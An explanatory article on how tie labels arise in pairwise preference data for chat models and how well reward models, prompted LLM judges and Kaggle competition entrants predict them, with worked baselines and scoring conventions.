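# Predicting ties in pairwise preference data

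## What is a tie in preference data, and what does it mean to predict one?

Pairwise preference data record comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. A rater, usually a person but sometimes a language model, reads both answers and marks the better one. AI developers use these records to train and rank chat models. Often the rater prefers neither answer, and the comparison is labeled a tie; some datasets use "draw", "neutral" or "no preference" instead. A decisive label names a winner. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers also build automatic judges to predict them. These judges predict winners fairly well, but their success on ties is often close to guessing, at least by some measures.

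UltraFeedback-binarized, a common training set whose quality scores come from GPT-4, includes a pair of answers to a prompt asking what activity Ninette de Valois was professionally involved in. One answer describes her as a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet in London, and adds "Confidence: 95%". The other gives the same facts in a slightly different order. GPT-4 scored both at 8.5, but the dataset lists the first as preferred and the second as rejected, as Guo, Yin and colleagues point out in *TODO* (2024).

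On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two models and learn the models' names only after voting. A visitor shown the same pair would have four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Most visitors would presumably press "tie" here, though someone who finds the confidence figure useful or irritating might not.

### Different situations, same label

The de Valois answers are about equally good. A rater also has no preference between two equally useless answers, and since 29 April 2023 Arena has had a "both are bad" button for them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe that vote with a simple model. A voter perceives the two answers as having qualities $q_a$ and $q_b$, and presses "both are bad" when $\max(q_a, q_b) < r$, where $r$ is the lowest quality the voter finds acceptable. Unlike a tie, which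 compares the answers with each other, this vote compares each answer with a standard, so a voter can reject both even when one is plainly less bad.

Use of the two buttons also changes differently over time. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. Many analysts merge the two anyway. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a platform for rating computer-using agents, keeps "both unacceptable" as a separate label because it describes quality, but counts it as a tie in the ratings because it expresses no preference.

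Strengths can also offset each other. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), annotators compared AI-written proofs on five dimensions, including conciseness, and regularly preferred one proof on some dimensions and the other on the rest. A rater who has to give one overall verdict on such a pair may well call it a tie, which hides real preferences in both directions. Ties on a single dimension looked more straightforward. When two proofs were similar, both annotators tended to record a tie independently, which suggests that these ties reflect similarity more than indecision. But this observation comes from a review of clear-cut cases, so it offers little evidence about ties that only one annotator recorded.

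A rater may also call a tie after seeing a difference but considering it too small to matter, like the order of facts about de Valois. That threshold depends partly on the instructions. *Aya Model* (2024), which introduces a multilingual language model, told annotators to use tie labels sparingly and offered "Both good" and "Both bad" as separate options. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, gave annotators a single "Both are equal" option. It told them to use that option only when they could not analyse the pair or when both answers were garbage, and to pick the better of two good answers. A tie in that dataset therefore means something close to the opposite of a tie on the de Valois pair.

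Finally, some raters do not compare the answers closely. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, argue that careless votes are often indistinguishable from careful votes on pairs of answers that differ little. They also ran a script that submitted 100 queries to the live Arena and always voted "tie", to avoid contaminating the rankings. Arena's records may therefore include ties cast by that script.

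A tie label rarely records which of these situations produced it, and a judge that predicts ties has to predict the mixture.

### Which judges can output a tie?

Here, a judge is any model that predicts or replaces a human comparison. The three common kinds are reward models, prompted language models and trained classifiers.

A reward model reads a prompt and one answer and returns a single number. To compare two answers, one subtracts their scores. Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give in this form:

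$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and the left side is the probability that $y_1$ wins. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The probabilities that $y_1$ wins and that $y_2$ wins add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) states that a tie has probability zero under Bradley-Terry.

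The correct Bradley-Terry probability is 50% both when raters are indifferent between two answers and when half firmly prefer one and half firmly prefer the other. A 50% prediction therefore does not by itself indicate a tie. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), an essay on variation in human labels, distinguishes the shared indifference of several people choosing "tie" from the disagreement in a split vote.

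Training alone doesn't fix this. The usual loss on a pair with a winner is $\log(1 + e^{r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}})$, which keeps falling as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. If the data contains only decisive labels, no example directly trains the model to give two answers the same score. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains reward models for generated video, reports that plain Bradley-Terry models often put sizeable gaps between the scores of a tied pair. Predicting ties with a reward model requires either a tie threshold (a score difference below which the comparison counts as a tie) or a statistical model that includes a tie outcome.

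One can also test how a reward model handles ties without asking for a tie label. Malik and colleagues wrote 102 prompts with many acceptable answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. For example, it may score red above green, as long as it scores both above a wrong answer by a larger margin.

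A prompted language model is a general chat model with instructions to compare two answers. It can return a tie if the instructions offer one, and otherwise it has to name a winner. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) reproduces the default prompt for MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models, which lets the judge choose A, B, or a tie (C). The judge prompt in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) has five options, with "slightly better" and "significantly better" in each direction and a tie in the middle. The output format can also change how often a judge calls ties.

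Trained classifiers learn from labelled comparisons to give a probability to each possible label, including ties if the training data include them. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) come close to this design in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*. They trained language models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes, and one version of their method gives a probability to each of the four buttons. Unusually for a judge, it uses the prompt and the identities of the two models but not their answers, so any success it has in predicting ties must come from the kind of question and the models involved.

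### Measuring success on ties

Suppose that people and a judge both label 100 pairs. The numbers are invented.

| Human label | Judge: first better | Judge: tie | Judge: second better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First better | 26 | 4 | 6 | 36 |
| Tie | 11 | 9 | 10 | 30 |
| Second better | 7 | 3 | 24 | 34 |
| Total | 44 | 16 | 40 | 100 |

Four measures come straight from the counts:

- The tie rate is the share of comparisons that someone labels as ties. It is 30% for the people and 16% for the judge.
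- Tie recall is the share of human ties that the judge also calls ties: 9 of 30, or 30%.
- Tie precision is the share of the judge's ties that people also called ties: 9 of 16, or 56%.
- Three-way accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge gives exactly the human label: 26 + 9 + 24, or 59%.

Published accuracies often leave out ties, which can make the same judge look much better. On the 63 pairs where both the people and the judge picked a winner, this judge is right on 50, or 79%. A judge that never outputs a tie cannot exceed 70% three-way accuracy on the full set of pairs, even if it picks every winner correctly.

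Log loss uses the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts. It is the average of $-\ln p$ over all pairs, where $p$ is the probability the judge gave to the human label; lower is better. If the human label is a tie, a judge that gave the tie a probability of 30% has a loss of 1.20 on that pair, and a judge that gave it 5% has a loss of 3.00. If neither judge named the tie as its verdict, recall would be the same for both on that pair.

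A plain Bradley-Terry model gives ties no probability, so its three-way log loss is infinite on data with ties. The common workaround, which *CoArena* and the early Arena leaderboard both use, is to count a tie as half a win for each side. This pulls the two scores together during fitting, but the fitted model still predicts only two outcomes.

### How common are ties?

In July 2023, LMSYS (2023), the research organization that then ran Chatbot Arena, released 33,000 conversations with votes. Guo and colleagues found that 29.4% of the votes are ties. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that ties make up roughly 30 to 40% of votes in three later arena datasets: 106,000 text comparisons, 24,000 comparisons between search-equipped models and 30,000 between models that process images.

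The tie rate depends on whether "both are bad" votes count as ties. Of the 1.8 million Arena votes that Chen and colleagues describe, 18.7% are ties and 17.0% are "both are bad", so merging them nearly doubles the tie rate to 35.7%. The merged rate also depends on when people voted, because "both are bad" votes became more common over time for the same models while ties did not.

The tie rate also depends on which models are paired. In the same log, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026, *Similar Models, Broken Odds*) found ties in 44% of votes between versions of one model and 35% of votes between unrelated models. These figures must include "both are bad" votes, because plain ties are too rare in the log to account for them. A site that often pairs versions of the same model should collect more ties, even with the same voters.

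Filtering can change the tie rate more than any of the factors above. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% among Arena model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes. Among the pairs whose decisive votes split most evenly, the median was 21.1%. Lee notes that pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes, so the filter probably selects for pairs that tie less often. A median over model pairs is also a different quantity from the share of all votes that are ties.

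Interface changes make tie rates harder to compare across years. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a release of 140,000 conversations that spans a redesign in May 2025. After the redesign, a user could vote, continue the same conversation with two new models and vote again, and one session reached 118 votes. For data from the new interface, LMArena counts only the first vote of each session in its statistics on prompts and languages. Anyone computing a tie rate also has to decide whether to count only first votes.

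In model-scored data, a tie occurs when two responses receive the same score, not when an annotator chooses a tie. Guo and colleagues found identical scores in 17.0% of UltraFeedback's pairs and in 12.1% of the binarized subset. In these pairs, GPT-4's ratings on several criteria happened to combine to the same number for both responses.

### Why predict them?

If ties are this common, discarding them changes the conclusions people draw from the remaining judgments. Lee measures how separable two models are by how far the win rate is from 50%. At the 10th percentile of model pairs, where differences are hard to detect, this margin is 0.133 with ties dropped and 0.105 with each tie counted as half a vote for each model. Counting ties this way raises the number of judgments needed to detect the difference reliably from 186 to 300. Lee says that dropping ties gives a best case. Automatic evaluation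 overstates separability in the same way if the judge never predicts ties.

Forcing a winner also causes problems. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, will keep making the "rejected" de Valois answer less likely even when the two answers have equal implied rewards. Guo and colleagues regard this as learning a preference that isn't there. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) similarly argues that a reward model will misjudge how strong preferences are if people's real preferences include ties but the labelling form has no option for them.

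The case for keeping ties is weaker when the goal is to rank models. Tang and colleagues tested four rating systems without updating ratings after draws. Predictions of later outcomes, including draws, improved by a relative 0.5 to 3%, depending on the system. They conclude that a draw mostly doesn't mean the two models are equally able. The two answers may still be equally good for that prompt, and a judge of individual pairs has to predict whether they are.

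## How well do judges predict ties, and what counts as chance?

The invented judge in the 100-pair example had a tie recall of 30%. Picking one of the three labels at random for every pair would find about a third of the ties, so the judge looks slightly worse than chance. But it called only 16 ties in 100 pairs. Calling ties on 16 random pairs would find about 16% of the human ties, and by that comparison the judge is almost twice as good as chance. Calling a judge "near chance" on ties therefore means little unless the report also states which method of random guessing it was compared with.

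### Three ways to guess

The simplest baseline is a uniform guess, which gives each of the three labels a probability of one third. Its expected three-way accuracy and tie recall are both 33.3%, and its log loss is $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$. Its tie precision equals the human tie rate because it predicts ties at random.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an influential early paper on prompted judges, also reports results for a judge made by fine-tuning Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, on 22,000 Arena votes. This judge had a three-way accuracy of 56.8%, against 33% for random guessing. On pairs that neither the voter nor the judge called a tie, its accuracy was 85.5%, against 50% for random guessing. The corresponding figures for GPT-4 were 66% and 87%.

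Vicuna's 56.8% is far above 33%, but it doesn't show any skill at ties. Suppose that 30% of votes are ties and that a judge never calls one. If it picks the right winner on 85% of the other pairs, its three-way accuracy is 0.85 × 70%, or about 60%. (This is somewhat generous to the judge that never calls ties. A judge that can call a tie may do so on the hardest pairs, which raises its score on the rest.)

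Always predicting the most common label is a stronger baseline for accuracy than guessing uniformly. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* reports that Arena had collected 1.37 million comparisons by September 2024, of which 43.3% were wins, 36.2% losses and 20.4% ties. Predicting "win" every time would give 43.3% accuracy, ten points more than a uniform guess. This strategy is useless as a baseline for tie recall, because its recall is 100% if ties are the most common label and 0% otherwise. Using the three shares as fixed probabilities lowers the log loss on these data from 1.099, the value for a uniform forecast, to about 1.055.

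Frick and colleagues call the equal-probability predictor "an extremely weak baseline" and add a second baseline that uses the models' average leaderboard positions. They tested both on 41,507 comparisons among 34 models. Their own system beat the leaderboard baseline by several times the margin by which that baseline beat equal probabilities.

Knowing which models produced the answers can help much more than that. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) predicted human preferences between AI-generated videos using only the names of the two video generators. These predictions matched 74 to 78% of the labels on three benchmarks, better than a leading reward model that had the videos as input. The paper left out ties, but a similar shortcut probably exists for them, since versions of the same model tie more often than unrelated models. A judge that had learned only to recognise related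 models could beat a uniform guess on ties without comparing the quality of the answers.

The third baseline calls ties at random, but as often as the judge does. Let $p$ be the human tie rate, $q$ the judge's tie rate and $b$ the share of pairs that both call ties. Random calls give $b = pq$ on average, so tie recall is $q$ and tie precision is $p$. For a real judge,

$$\frac{\text{tie recall}}{q} = \frac{\text{tie precision}}{p} = \frac{b}{pq}.$$

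This ratio, often called lift, is 1 for random calls. The invented judge has a lift of 0.09 / (0.30 × 0.16), or 1.9. A judge can raise its recall just by calling more ties, and lift corrects for this. But a judge that called a single tie in 1,000 pairs, correctly, would have a lift of $1/p$, the highest possible, and would still miss almost every tie.

### PersonaJudge

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to apply all three baselines to real judgments. In the study, 32 professional annotators compared answers from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, picking the more helpful answer in one task and the more harmless one in the other. Each task had 21 annotators, and ten people did both. Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task, for 4,200 judgments in total. The interface presented "neutral" as an equally valid choice. Annotators chose it for 43.9% of harmlessness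 pairs, more often than they chose either answer, and for 31.1% of helpfulness pairs.

The language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier then tried to predict each annotator's labels. The prompt contained one, two, four or eight of that person's earlier judgments. Some versions added the person's spoken explanation of each judgment, a log of their mouse and keyboard activity, or both. The model first predicted whether the annotator would have a preference. If it predicted no preference, that counted as a tie; otherwise, it received a second prompt to predict which answer the annotator would prefer.

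When asked about ties separately but given no examples, the four models called ties on only 0.9% to 2.3% of harmlessness pairs and 0.1% to 4.0% of helpfulness pairs. Even if all of those calls had been correct, no model's tie recall could have exceeded about 5% on harmlessness or 13% on helpfulness. On harmlessness, DeepSeek-R1 and Nova Premier had three-way accuracies of 41.9% and 42.8%, so both did worse than if they had always answered "tie".

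The models called many more ties when given examples. He and colleagues' confusion matrices, which pool all four models and all types and numbers of examples, imply a tie rate of about 27% on harmlessness and 14% on helpfulness. The table compares the pooled judge with guessing. "Tie-or-winner accuracy" is how often the judge correctly predicts whether the annotator named a winner, regardless of which response won. That row and the random baselines are calculated from the published rates.

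| | Judge | Uniform guess | Random ties at the judge's rate | Never a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness: tie recall | 35.6% | 33.3% | 27% | 0% |
| Harmlessness: tie precision | 59.0% | 43.9% | 43.9% | none called |
| Harmlessness: tie-or-winner accuracy | 61% | 52% | 53% | 56% |
| Helpfulness: tie recall | 24.2% | 33.3% | 14% | 0% |
| Helpfulness: tie precision | 52.2% | 31.1% | 31.1% | none called |
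| Helpfulness: tie-or-winner accuracy | 70% | 56% | 63% | 69% |

The judge predicts ties better than random calls made at its own tie rate, with a lift of about 1.3 on harmlessness and 1.7 on helpfulness. When it calls a tie, the annotator has usually called one too. Its tie recall is barely above that of a uniform guess on harmlessness and well below it on helpfulness, so that comparison alone would suggest that the judge can't recognise ties.

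The judge's results look weaker in the last row for each task. A judge that never called a tie would be right about whether there was a winner on 56% of harmlessness pairs and 69% of helpfulness pairs. The actual judge improves on this by about 4 points and less than 1 point, respectively. Calling a tie instead of a winner raises this accuracy only if the call is more likely right than wrong. On helpfulness, the precision of the judge's tie calls is 52%, so they introduce almost as many errors as they fix.

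Lift tends to be higher when ties are rarer, so the higher lift on helpfulness doesn't mean that the judge was better at recognising ties there. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what the two tie rates would produce by chance, is 0.16 on harmlessness and 0.17 on helpfulness. Kappa is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement, so the agreement here is better than chance but weak, and about the same on both tasks.

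The biggest source of uncertainty in these figures is an inconsistency in the published tables for harmlessness. The table of label shares puts the four models' tie rates between 10% and 20%, averaging about 15%, while the recall and precision figures imply 27%. Both can't be right for the same predictions, because at a 15% tie rate the judge could not have found 35.6% of the ties even with perfect precision. The comparison between 59.0% precision and the 43.9% human tie rate is safer than the recall comparison because it doesn't depend on the judge's tie rate. For helpfulness, the two tables are nearly consistent.

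He and colleagues skipped the first step for two helpfulness annotators who had called very few ties, so the judge could never call a tie for them. This gives the judge some correct information about who rarely calls ties, which raises its pooled precision relative to the pooled tie rate. If those two annotators called almost no ties, the tie rate among the other 19 was about 34%, and the judge's lift falls from 1.7 to about 1.5, which is still better than random calls.

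A judge could achieve some lift by learning which people call many ties, without learning anything about which pairs are ties. The design limits this because He and colleagues balanced the examples for the first step between ties and preferences whenever there was more than one example. An annotator who calls ties on 70% of pairs and one who calls them on 20% would both appear to call ties half the time. But a person's explanations might still reveal a reluctance to choose, and the pooled figures can't separate lift that comes from knowing the person from lift that comes from knowing which pairs are ties.

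Some annotators' tie habits greatly affect how well models predict their labels. Without examples, the four models matched annotator 17's harmlessness labels on only 5 to 18% of pairs, presumably because that person called nearly everything a tie while the models nearly always named a winner. With four examples, the models' average accuracy for the same person was 77.5%.

Such habits seem to persist across tasks. Ten people labeled both harmlessness and helpfulness, and their tie rates on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.728. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9, so the habit probably persists, but how strongly is unclear. The judge's accuracy in reproducing each person's labels was only weakly correlated across the two tasks, at 0.181.

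This suggests a much harder baseline, which always predicts each annotator's most frequent label. On the pairs where at least two of the three annotators agreed, this baseline scores 50.2% on harmlessness and 46.4% on helpfulness, while the judge scores 49.0% and 52.7%. He et al. found no statistically significant advantage for the judge on either task. However, the baseline has an advantage because it uses each annotator's label frequencies, which the judge can't infer from the balanced examples.

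Examples helped the judges find ties but seem to have made them worse at picking winners. On harmlessness, average three-way accuracy rose only from 45.2% to 48.0%, although the judges were now finding over a third of the ties. Without examples, they must have picked the right answer on at least 78% of the pairs where the annotator named a winner. With examples, the figure is about 72%, even counting only the pairs where the judges also named a winner.

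The pooled results include many poor set-ups. The best overall was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and spoken explanations, which reached 58.1% three-way accuracy on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness. Its success on ties may therefore also be higher than the pooled figures. All four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### The Kaggle competition

Judges that output probabilities can assign a probability to a tie without having to predict one. The largest public test of such judges was a competition with $100,000 in prizes, which LMSYS (2024) announced in May 2024 with Kaggle, a machine learning contest website. Entrants trained on over 55,000 Arena comparisons between more than 70 language models, then predicted the votes on 25,000 hidden comparisons.

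The score was log loss over three labels: first model wins, second model wins, or tie. *LoRA-LiteE* (2024) describes a judge trained on 57,477 Arena comparisons and uses both log loss and three-way accuracy. On a tied pair, log loss gives a judge credit for assigning a higher probability to a tie, even if the judge's most likely label is still a win for one model.

Most entrants did not get far below 1.099, the log loss of a uniform guess. The contest tracker clist.by lists results for individual competitors, and 79th place had a log loss of 0.99, a strong result in a contest with 1,849 teams. This corresponds to giving the actual vote a probability of 37%, as a geometric average, instead of 33%. The competitor listed in 1,231st place scored 1.09. A forecaster could nearly match that score while ignoring the answers. If 30% of votes are ties and the rest split evenly, using these shares as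 fixed probabilities gives a log loss of 1.096.

A log loss of 0.99 doesn't show that a judge can predict ties. Suppose that a judge gives every pair the same tie probability $t$, equal to the true tie rate. Its log loss is

$$L = -t\ln t - (1-t)\ln(1-t) + (1-t)L_w,$$

where $L_w$ is its log loss on which answer won, among pairs with a winner. If $t$ is 0.3, then $L = 0.61 + 0.7L_w$, and a total of 0.99 requires $L_w$ to be about 0.54. A judge achieves this if it gives its chosen winner 77% of the non-tie probability and is right 77% of the time. So an entrant could have beaten more than 1,700 teams without any idea which pairs were ties. The best entrants probably had some idea, but the overall score can't separate that from skill at picking winners.

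The winning team put most of its effort into better probabilities. *Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions*, by Golubev, who came 33rd, explains that the winners first trained very large models, such as Llama3-70B and Qwen2-72B, on five different splits of the data. They then trained the much smaller Gemma2-9B to reproduce the large models' probabilities, once for each split, and averaged the five results into a single model. Probabilities give a model more to learn from than votes because they can show that a tie was slightly more likely than a win for the first answer, where a vote would record only "tie".

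When the two answers were identical, the fourth-place team replaced its model's prediction with 0.88 for a tie and 0.06 for each answer, according to the team's own description, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *4th Place Solution for the Kaggle Competition* (2024). When only one answer was empty, the team gave the other a 0.88 chance of winning and left 0.08 for a tie.

Under log loss, the best fixed tie probability for identical answers is the share of those pairs that voters call ties, so 0.88 would be ideal if voters named a winner on 12% of them. The team had noticed errors in the votes, and log loss penalizes confident mistakes severely. If a voter names a winner between identical answers, the team's prediction has a loss of 2.8 on that pair, while a tie probability of 0.99 would have had a loss of 5.3. Carefully instructed raters may do much better than Arena voters. When Li and colleagues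 showed raters the same video clip twice, the raters called all 64 of these pairs ties.

### Missed ties and false ties

A judge can name a winner on a pair that people call a tie, or call a tie on a pair where people name a winner. *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences* (Kusunoki, Ochiai and colleagues, 2026) counts both kinds of mistake for models that predict how listeners rate speech.

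Kusunoki and colleagues used ratings for 23 systems that clean up noisy recordings. They counted two systems as tied if their average listener ratings differed by no more than 0.125 points, and applied the same threshold to the ratings predicted by six models. One model, NISQA, predicted a winner where listeners had a tie in 20.6% of all comparisons between systems, and predicted a tie where listeners had a winner in 4.0%. Most of the six models made the first error more often than the second. Each model picked the wrong winner in at most 7.6% of comparisons, but confused a tie with a winner, in either direction, in 20.8% to 40.4%.

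We would expect part of this from any noisy score. A tie lies between the two wins, so a small error can move a comparison into or out of the tie range, but only a larger one can reverse the winner. The same threshold also may not suit both sets of ratings. If NISQA spreads its scores more widely than listeners do, more of its differences will exceed 0.125 even if it ranks every system correctly.

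PersonaJudge's mistakes have a similar pattern. In about 28% of all harmlessness pairs, the judge picked a winner where humans had called a tie. In 11%, it called a tie where humans had picked a winner. For helpfulness, the figures were 24% and 7%.

These gaps show that judges call fewer ties than people do, which doesn't mean they can't recognise ties. Any judge that calls fewer ties than people will miss more ties than it falsely calls, and the difference between the two error rates equals the difference between the two tie rates. That difference is 16.6 percentage points for NISQA and about 17 points for PersonaJudge on both tasks. A judge could remove the asymmetry by calling more ties at random, without getting any better at telling ties from wins.

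The ties in the speech result come from comparing systems' average ratings, not from individual votes. Each average covers many listeners and recordings, so one rater's indecision or carelessness has little effect. Many of these ties were still predicted as wins for one system, so noisy raters can't fully explain missed ties, at least in comparisons between systems.

### What to do with ties when scoring

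The scoring rule can change a judge's result as much as the baseline can. The invented judge scored 59% on all pairs and 79% without the pairs that either the human or the judge called a tie. Excluding only the human ties and counting the judge's ties on the remaining pairs as wrong gives 71%. Another rule gives full credit for an exact match and half credit when only one side called a tie, which yields 73%.

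The chance level changes too. Under the half-credit rule, a judge that called every pair a tie would score 65%, with full credit for the 30 human ties and half credit for the other 70 pairs. Picking every winner by coin flip would score 50%. So a score of 73% under this rule is less impressive than a comparison with 50% suggests.

IsoVRBench shows how much this matters for published rankings. Li and colleagues built 8,000 pairs of AI-generated videos, each containing an original and a version that should be worse in a known way. For example, some of the worse versions have segments of the original in the wrong order, and some come from a weaker video generator. The original is always the correct answer, so the benchmark contains no true ties, and a reward model that gives both videos the same score has failed to detect a difference. Li and colleagues count such ties as wrong in their main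 results and exclude them in a separate table. The half-credit figures below are calculated from their accuracies and tie rates.

| Reward model | Tie rate | Ties count as wrong | Half credit | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 0% | 73.3% (1st) | 73.5% (1st) | 73.6% (1st) |
| PickScore | 0% | 69.7% (2nd) | 69.7% | 69.7% (5th) |
| VideoScore v1 | 7% | 66.2% (5th) | 69.7% | 70.3% (3rd) |
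| VisionReward | 21% | 58.0% (7th) | 68.5% (6th) | 71.3% (2nd) |
| LiFT | 61% | 19.5% (9th) | 50.0% (9th) | 50.7% (9th) |

VisionReward ranks seventh of nine models when ties count as wrong and second when ties are excluded, even though its predictions are the same in both cases. PickScore almost never ties and its accuracy stays the same, but it falls from second to fifth when ties are excluded because the models around it are no longer scored on their difficult pairs.

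LiFT shows even more clearly how "chance" can mislead. It is almost exactly at chance on the pairs where it picks a winner, as the last two columns also suggest. Its 19.5% seems far worse than a coin flip because it ties on 61% of pairs. A coin flip on the remaining 39% would also be right on 19.5% of all pairs.

Counting ties as wrong makes sense for IsoVRBench, because raters agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of the pairs they checked, but it makes less sense for a benchmark on which people often see no difference. Dropping ties is common in published reward-model benchmarks, according to Li and colleagues, but on any data it lets a judge raise its score by calling a tie whenever it is unsure. Half credit removes much of that incentive, since a tie then earns the same as a coin flip would on average. When the data contain no ties, none of these conventions measures whether a judge's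 ties are correct. Measuring that requires human tie labels, and tie recall and precision reported together with both tie rates.

### Which "near chance" claim survives?

On He and colleagues' data, prompted judges given examples were only slightly better at deciding whether a pair was a tie than a judge that never calls ties. They were right 4 percentage points more often on harmlessness and less than 1 point more often on helpfulness. Without examples, the same models hardly ever called a tie.

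These judges' tie calls were better than random, contrary to the broader claim that judges do no better than chance. Annotators agreed with 52 to 59% of the judges' tie calls, compared with 31 to 44% of random ones. The judges still missed 64% of the ties on harmlessness and 76% on helpfulness. How serious those misses are depends partly on how many of the missed ties a second person would have called.

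## Do people agree on which pairs are ties?

Most preference datasets have one human label per pair, so they can't show whether a second person would call the same pairs ties. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, had six colleagues label the same 120 pairs of AI-written answers, with ties allowed. They left out one annotator, who agreed with the others less than the others agreed among themselves. In 63% of disagreements between two of the remaining five, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner.

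On average, the five called ties on 23% of pairs, and any two of them gave the same label on about 56%. From these figures one can work out roughly what happened when two annotators labeled the same pair:

| Labels from two annotators | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 47% |
| One tie, one winner | 28% |
| Opposite winners | 16% |
| Both ties | 9% |

When one annotator called a tie, a second annotator also called one about 40% of the time (9% out of 23%). Random tie calls at the same rate would have matched 23% of the time. A judge that behaved like one of these annotators would miss about 60% of another annotator's ties.

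### Kappa and the best judge

The formula for Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, is

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides kept their label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. Two annotators who each call 23% of pairs ties, and split their other votes evenly between the two answers, would agree on 35% of pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 56%, kappa is 0.32.

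For pairs on which two annotators both picked a side, Casu and colleagues report a much higher mean kappa of 0.68. Part of that increase probably comes from how they coded the votes. They seem to have recorded each vote as one of the six models that wrote the answers, which lowers the expected chance agreement from about one in two to about one in six. In the table above, two annotators who both picked a side picked the same one about 74% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.5 when there are only two options. Leaving out ties also removes many of the closest pairs, where people would probably disagree more about the winner too. Even so, the annotators agreed better on winners than on all three labels.

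Casu and colleagues compared language-model judges with people using a version of kappa that gives half credit when one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner. The five annotators, each scored against the other four, got between 0.30 and 0.41, and six judges got between 0.21 and 0.32. The best judge was DiffusionGemma, which refines a whole block of text at once instead of writing word by word. It agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, although with a standard error of 0.04 it could be somewhat worse than a typical annotator. The score also combines agreement on ties with agreement on winners, so it doesn't show that the judge was as good as a person at finding ties.

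### Where people draw the line

Casu and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to differences in how much better an answer must be before an annotator prefers it. This is a guess, because they didn't ask the annotators for reasons. Suppose two annotators both see the first answer as better by 0.5 on some scale. If one calls a tie when the difference is below 0.2 and the other when it is below 0.8, the first picks a winner and the second calls a tie. Both would call a tie if the difference were 0.1, and both would pick a winner if it were 1.

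*iSplit LBI* (2019) turns this into a statistical model. Rater $u$ gives the answers scores $s_i^u$ and $s_j^u$ and has a personal threshold $\lambda^u$. The rater picks answer $i$ if

$$s_i^u - s_j^u + \epsilon > \lambda^u,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise, and calls a tie if the left side is smaller in size than $\lambda^u$. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) uses a similar idea to simulate observers, drawing their thresholds from a normal distribution with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.3. With those numbers, about 75% of observers would call a tie on a difference of 0.5, half on a difference of 0.7, and 16% on a difference of 1. The stable personal tie rates in PersonaJudge also fit this account.

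But thresholds can't be the only difference between raters. If they were, two raters would never pick opposite winners, yet Casu and colleagues' annotators did so on about 16% of pairs. Any pair that one rater called a tie would also be called a tie by every rater who calls ties more often. If raters' tie rates were then spread evenly from 0% to 46%, averaging 23%, a second rater would share two-thirds of the first rater's ties, not 40%. The annotators must also have disagreed about how large the differences were, or have been inconsistent from one pair to the next.

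### Preferences between identical samples

Some people seem reluctant to call ties. Food researchers can measure this by serving the same product twice, as a "placebo" pair, and offering a "no preference" option. Kim, Lee and colleagues did this with potato chips, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (2008). A majority of consumers reported a preference between identical samples. Consumers showed slightly fewer false preferences when asked how much they liked each sample instead of which they preferred.

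Lam, King and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, gave 90 consumers chips and fruit drinks in three kinds of test, one of which included an identical pair. Fewer than 30% chose "no preference" in each test. Some of those who chose it could tell the two products apart and others couldn't, so this label also mixes indifference with failure to notice a difference. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, report that the share of people who express a preference between identical samples can depend on the kind of product. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, describe using identical ("placebo") pairs to identify consumers who avoid the "no preference" option and excluding them from the analysis.

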